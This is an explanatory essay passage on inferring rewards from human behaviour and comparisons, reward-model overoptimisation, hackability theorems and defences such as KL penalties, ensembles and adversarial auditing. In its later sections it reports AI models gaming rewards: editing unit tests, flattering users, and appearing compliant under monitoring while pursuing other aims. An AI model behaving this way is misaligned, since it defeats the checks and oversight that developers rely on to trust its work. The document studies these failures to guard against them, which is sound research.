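In the driver example, assuming that people don't want to hit cyclists rules out the driver who wants the opposite and the one who wants nothing, but not the one who wants to make exactly those movements. Assuming that the driver plans rationally doesn't rule him out either, because a perfect planner with that strange reward would miss the exits on purpose. The observer also has to assume that people mostly care about outcomes, such as arriving on time, rather than particular turns of the steering wheel.

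Such assumptions seem modest for driving, because almost everyone agrees that a missed exit is a mistake. They are less modest when people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. To learn people's values in such cases, a machine would have to assume one view of what is rational. This also applies to assistance games, where the prior and the behavioural model contain the normative assumptions.

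Another option is to learn the planner from data. An early version of work by Shah and colleagues (2019) starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit a person with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. Another version trains the planner on tasks where the reward is already known, which requires the person's biases to be similar in those tasks and the tasks that matter. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found in their experiments that learning the planner and the reward in separate steps poses significant practical difficulties.

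### Closed cafés and late papers

Steinhardt and Evans, machine learning researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, describe more ordinary ways an algorithm can misread people. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the algorithm will infer that they enjoy resetting them. If it wrongly assumes that a person could have taken some action, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it.

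In their most detailed example, another Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last one. A rational person who thought the paper worth the effort would write it at once, because finishing early is slightly better. Many people instead discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward or cost by $1+kD$ if it is $D$ days away. Suppose that $k=1$, writing the paper costs 1 point of effort, and a reward of 5 arrives three days later. Writing today is then worth $-1+5/4=0.25$, while planning to write tomorrow is worth $-1/2+5/5=0.5$. Alice therefore puts it off every day until the deadline, when the only alternative is not writing the paper, which is worth 0.

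Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on a case like this. The standard model assumes optimal choices with some noise. After Alice had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote it, the model treated her whole record as noise, and the probability returned roughly to its initial value. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

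Long plans can also make a wrong model of someone's reward predict better than a nearly correct one. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something on day 100, a model in which the person likes boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but makes a few small errors could score lower. One objection is that the right model should also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but warn that simpler models have sometimes predicted better than models closer to the real mechanism. Companies should therefore probably be wary of judging an inferred reward by how well it predicts everyday behaviour.

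### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Every behavioural model is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate identify the harmless errors under two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard in many cases. It correctly identifies the optimal policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. This doesn't cover someone who procrastinates eight days out of nine, because they delay more often than they take the best action.

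By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value for how sharply the person chooses. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a driver takes the best one 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent. The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best route but infers that the other two are equally good. If the best route closes, the inferred rewards give the taxi no basis for choosing between the other two. The maximum-entropy model similarly tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness, and the model of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no errors by either standard.

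In all three models, even a tiny mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities makes it impossible to guarantee that the error in the inferred reward stays below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, suppose the taxi driver's true rewards are 89 and −94, and the driver discounts at 0.9. An algorithm that assumes 0.91 will infer a reward that favours charging, although at that discount factor the driver's true reward favours going directly. Rewards like these are odd for charging a car, but taking out a loan or drinking heavily can bring a large gain now and a large loss later. Researchers also tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and a person who discounts hyperbolically doesn't have one constant discount factor.

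Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. This is less serious than it sounds, because it happens when someone hardly prefers one option to the other. A person who values one option 0.001 points above another chooses it 50.02 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.98 percent of the time. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof depends on such tiny rewards and suggest excluding them.

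*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2023) is more hopeful. It shows that small, carefully chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but under certain conditions the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Experiments with simulated and human data supported this. Skalse and Abate object that the study measures error by the plain distance between rewards, which can be tiny even when two rewards have opposite rankings. They also object that it assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide, and note that it doesn't establish whether one of its main mathematical conditions normally holds.

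Both results can be right, since one concerns what could happen and the other what happens under favourable conditions. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong models of human biases caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. Improving the behavioural model therefore seems worthwhile, even though no model can be perfect.

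### What comparisons reveal

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, but comparisons of whole rides from the same starting point do not reveal shaping, because it subtracts the same amount from every ride. Skalse and Abate prove that even a complete set of preferences over all lotteries of such rides leaves shaping and the scale of the reward undetermined. Those preferences do rule out redistribution, because people can compare individual outcomes directly.

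Comparisons of short clips can also distinguish a shaped reward from the original. Suppose people compare one step towards the charging station with one step straight to the airport. The original rewards for these steps are −1 and 4. If people judge clips by total reward, as the Bradley–Terry model in the earlier section assumes, they prefer the direct step 99 percent of the time. Under the shaped rewards of 89 and 4, they would practically always prefer the step towards the charging station.

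But people may not judge clips this way. A clip in which a taxi speeds towards a wall contains no crash, yet most viewers would rate it badly. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Bradley Knox, who led the study of driving rewards in the first section, and other colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones:

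$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The model gives the probability of preferring clip 1 as $\sigma(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)$. In their experiment, it predicted real people's preferences better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues' judges may have been doing something similar when they rewarded progress towards overtaking in Enduro.

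If people judge by regret, comparisons lose their advantage over demonstrations. Going to charge has a regret of 0 and driving directly 0.4, so people prefer the charging clip 60 percent of the time. The shaped reward gives the same figure, because shaping lowers $V^*$ and $Q^*$ by the same amount.

With unlimited data, a correct behavioural model and a known level of noise, the kinds of evidence compare as follows:

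| Evidence | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Everything except which actions are best |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons of single steps by reward | A constant added to every step |
| Comparisons of clips by regret | Shaping and redistribution |

If the company assumes people judge by total reward when they judge by regret, it will mistake negative regret for the reward. Driving directly then gets a reward of −0.4, and the taxi's other steps get 0. This gives the right choice at a discount factor of 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.8. Comparing equally long clips also can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, which matters here because charging takes two steps. If the reward model scores every step 1 point lower, charging is worth −1.9 and driving directly −1.4, so the taxi makes the wrong choice even at 0.9.

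For a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, the two models predict the same preferences, because the regrets of two answers to the same prompt differ by as much as their rewards. The distinction matters again when people compare excerpts from the work of an agent that takes many steps. A developer who asks them which excerpt is better should find out whether they are judging what the agent has achieved so far or how promising its position looks.

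## Whether a learned reward survives being optimised

Suppose the taxi company has plenty of ratings, knows how its passengers judge rides, and has a reward model that predicts their ratings almost perfectly. Training the taxi on that model can still produce a bad taxi. The model learned from the taxi's past rides, but training moves the taxi towards the rides that the model scores highest. Some of those are excellent, and others are bad rides that the model overrates.

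### One bad plan in a hundred

Suppose the taxi can choose among 100 plans for a trip. Ninety-nine are worth between 4 and 6 points, spread evenly, and the reward model scores each of them correctly. The last plan, which involves driving very close to cyclists, is worth −3, but the model gives it 7. The model's average error is only 0.1 points, because it is wrong by 10 points on one plan in 100. Choosing plans at random would earn the taxi 4.92 points on average, but choosing the plan with the highest score earns it −3, which is 9 points less than the best plan is worth.

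Lowering the average error doesn't solve this. If a plan makes up a share $p$ of the data and the model overrates it by $E$ points, it adds only $pE$ to the average error. With one such plan in 10,000, the average error would be 0.001 points, but the taxi would still choose that plan because it scores highest, however rare it is in the data.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can optimise a learned reward before the results get worse. Checking real quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,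 on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold one.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured the distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

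$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero:

$$d^\star=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^\star)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, the gain peaks at 0.625 with only 12 answers, and choosing from more makes the result worse.

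Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked higher and later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

The small reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. A developer without a gold model sees only the rising score. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the reward keeps climbing while results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

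Random errors alone can't explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's errors are independent of real quality, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 2 points better than average. Half of the gain in score comes from errors, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

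Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used to describe overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

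The gold model is also a simplification, because it can't reproduce cases where raters are wrong about what they want. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### More data, larger models and judges that reason

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to ask how much extra comparisons help. They first studied a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point and has $M$ comparisons to learn from, its gain is at most

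$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data set a limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't help anyone find something better than the best of those. The best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, which grows very slowly.

With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$, a 37 percent increase for 500 times as much data. The formula also suggests that with ten times as many comparisons, the KL divergence can be about 2.3 higher before further optimisation risks overoptimisation.

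In the experiments, each reward model's highest gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fit explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels and the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with policy training and human raters to future work.

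Larger reward models help up to a point. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, found that most of the benefit came from increasing model size from 1 to 8 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the gap between the scores of good and bad videos shrank on unfamiliar material, possibly because the larger model had overfitted its training data.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether generative reward models provide a better training signal if they reason before giving a verdict. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model had learned to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it. Some judges reasoned first and others answered immediately. Each judge then compared new stories from a language model while that model trained with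 DPO.

When comparing human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size than the judges that answered immediately, but they usually did worse as a source of reward. In seven of eight matched settings, the writer trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold rating. One reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3 percent accuracy. Malik and colleagues' benchmark experiments gave similar results, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites others in which more accurate reward models didn't produce stronger language models.

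The reversal is less certain. The gold model also answers without reasoning and comes from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share the preferences of the judges that answer immediately. When a different judge compared the best stories from two of the settings, those judges' writers won only 42 of 80 comparisons. High ratings didn't guarantee variety either, since in one setting 94 percent of the stories from the best-rated version of the writer began with the same line.

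The benefit of a larger judge was clearer. A writer with 4 billion parameters did best with the 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately, so it can help to use a judge larger than the model it trains. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the largest writer peaked after about 130 training steps, while a writer half its size peaked after about 320. Gao and colleagues found no such effect. Their larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one and diverged less in the same number of steps. The two studies used different training methods and reward models, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

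### When a proxy can be hacked

The experiments show that learned rewards fail under pressure, but they can't show whether a better reward model would be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this mathematically. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

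Here $J_1$ is the expected return under the true reward, and $J_2$ is the expected return under the proxy, the function that stands in for it. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always either cleans a given room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 points but gets only 0.5 from the proxy. Cleaning just the attic is worth 1 point and gets 1 from the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

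Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every proxy. If the agent can choose from all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, which potential shaping ensures, or gives them all the same return. The proof is simplest when the agent can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Rescale each reward so that these policies score 1 and 0. Now suppose a third policy scores 0.6 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both, so switching from the third policy to the coin toss raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. To be unhackable, the proxy must give every policy the same score as the true reward.

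The problem remains even if we consider only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward, except in a degenerate case that a later paper pointed out, but someone still has to find the proxy.

A learned reward is almost never exactly right, so this theorem covers practically all of them. It doesn't imply that training will find the policies that the reward ranks in the wrong order, or that the loss will be large. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change. The dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low, but the agent is very unlikely to discover it. They advise using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting and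 validating the policies before deployment, which is sensible even if the definition is too strict.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition closer to what developers worry about. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the reference policy:

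$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r})<J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward model with one bad plan in 100 meets this definition. If the reference taxi chooses plans at random, the model's scores correlate with the true values at about 0.3, but the plan with the highest score earns −3 instead of 4.92.

### Exploiting an imperfect world model

An agent that plans inside a world model can fail even with the true reward, because it may choose a plan that works only in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this problem the same way as hackability. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

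The proof for rewards doesn't carry over, because doubling a reward doubles every return, while changing a transition probability can affect returns in complicated ways. The paper instead looks at small changes to a policy. If a small change raises the predicted return but lowers the real one, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy, the model and the environment must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. So when the agent can choose from all policies, practically every imperfect world model is exploitable. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a safe alternative for world models.

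Fortunately, the size of the mistake has a limit. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability the model gives to any set of next states. The model and the environment can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ points each as long as the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

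If the taxi's world model is wrong by at most one percentage point and the company tolerates a disagreement of 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A rougher rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires a model error of about 0.01 percentage points, so a horizon roughly ten times as long needs a model about 100 times as accurate. This is a worst case, like the bound on errors in imagined rides, and a real model may be safe for much longer. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states.

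### Training a fresh agent

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a harder test, freezing the reward after training and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The taxi company would have to do the same if it bought a different car or adopted a better learning algorithm. Ng and Russell argued for learning rewards because rewards should transfer.

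The first experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A program compared clips according to the true reward, using the Bradley–Terry model. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but fresh agents trained on the reward learned from its clips ran worse. The number of comparisons was the same, so the difference probably came from the behaviour they covered. The better agent had produced mostly clips of good running, so its reward model had learned to tell good running from slightly better running but had few examples of the clumsy movements that a fresh agent has to improve on.

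In a simpler task with two connected rooms, an agent earned reward by staying in the inner one. The original agents spent nearly all their time there, so their reward models had little evidence about the outer room and sometimes scored parts of it very highly. The original agents still did well because they rarely went to those parts, but many of the fresh agents found them and earned almost nothing.

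A company that needs only the original policy can keep it and discard the reward, but McKinney and colleagues argue that the company has then learned a policy from preferences rather than a reward. The experiments used simple tasks, and the effect of training time seen in HalfCheetah didn't appear in the two-room task, so the causes may vary. Still, the test takes little work compared with collecting the judgements, and any developer who plans to reuse a reward model should probably run it.

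### Learned rewards and hand-written tests

The term reward hacking covers failures that need different repairs. If a chatbot flatters its users because raters liked agreement, it has exploited a learned reward, and better ratings could correct the reward model. If a coding agent edits the unit tests or writes the expected outputs into its program, it has exploited a check that a person wrote. More ratings won't repair that check, so someone has to hide the tests, protect them or make them cover more cases.

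Both failures have reached frontier models. OpenAI's goblins came from a score for style, which no unit test could measure. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is mainly relevant to tests. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites it for models that modify unit tests instead of solving the problem. More worryingly, it also cites the Anthropic paper for the finding that a model that has learned to exploit its reward in one setting can learn to appear compliant under monitoring and pursue other aims when nobody is watching.

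If that is right, a poorly written test can harm behaviour that has nothing to do with the test. Beigi and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own experiment. They trained a small language model to exploit a reward model on coding problems, and its rate of sycophancy, or giving in to users who wrongly disagree, rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training it to exploit sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. The researchers deliberately trained the model to cheat, so cheating may carry over less to other tasks in ordinary training. A learned reward model also scored the code, so the experiment can't separate the effects of bad tests from those of a bad reward model.

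### What the remedies achieve

The same researchers compared several defences on three language models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Code that passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
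| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model refitted on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change is good or bad. In the example with 100 plans, suppose the taxi starts by choosing at random. With a strong penalty ($\beta=2$), the best policy picks the bad plan 2.6 percent of the time and averages 4.96 points, barely more than the original 4.92. With a weak penalty ($\beta=0.2$), it picks the bad plan 94 percent of the time and averages −2.4 points.

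The table shows the same trade-off, with the penalty reducing sycophancy but also lowering helpfulness by 9 points. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. The best penalty strength also varies. For the story writers, Raychev and colleagues got the highest gold ratings with the weakest penalty they tried, so their stronger penalties had limited real improvement.

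An ensemble averages several reward models, which helps when their errors are independent. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. In McKinney and colleagues' task with two rooms, an ensemble of five removed the failure, and every fresh agent did at least as well as the agent that had trained alongside the reward, because the models rarely overrated the same place. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Reward models that learned from the same raters may all score flattery too highly, and in the table, sycophancy was still almost 50 percent with the ensemble.

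Refitting the reward model on the policy's latest behaviour is how PARED stopped rewarding ever longer answers. Gao and colleagues calculated what this could achieve in reinforcement learning. If the coefficients stay the same and the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\beta d$, while going from ten to eleven adds only $0.10\beta d$. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports the same shrinking gains from repeated retraining. The formula also suggests that refitting doesn't help with the random errors that lower $\alpha$. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest that if a company refits only on the latest rides, its reward model may no longer be able to train a new policy from scratch, so the company should keep some comparisons of bad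 driving.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*, so maximizing such a reward does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't ensure any improvement over the reference policy.

Adversarial auditing, the method that Beigi and colleagues propose, searches for exploits before the real training starts. One language model, the hacker, learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model without being caught. A small network, the auditor, learns to catch it by reading the reward model's internal activations instead of its score. For each answer, the auditor estimates the probability $A$ that the quality is genuine. The real policy then trains on

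$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severely to punish suspicious answers (it isn't a discount factor here). Among answers with very high scores, the reward model gave genuine ones 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89, so its score was almost useless for telling them apart. The auditor gave the genuine ones 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, a genuine answer with a typical $A$ and a score of 0.9 keeps 0.71, while an exploit keeps 0.04. The formula needs positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

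Among the methods that use reinforcement learning, auditing had the best result in every column of the table except helpfulness, where training without a defence scored slightly higher. It also beat refitting the reward model on the same hacker's answers, which suggests that the auditor adds something beyond the extra data. An auditor trained on either sycophancy or excessive length detected the other fairly well, but was not much better than chance at detecting cheating on code. The auditor stays frozen while the real policy trains, so a policy more capable than the hacker could find exploits that the auditor has never seen.

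Auditing also can't correct the judgements that the reward model learned from. The auditor learns what genuine quality looks like mainly from answers that raters preferred and that were then checked against a separate measure of the task. A taxi company may have no such measure, and its auditor would then learn that any dangerous ride passengers rated highly was genuinely good.
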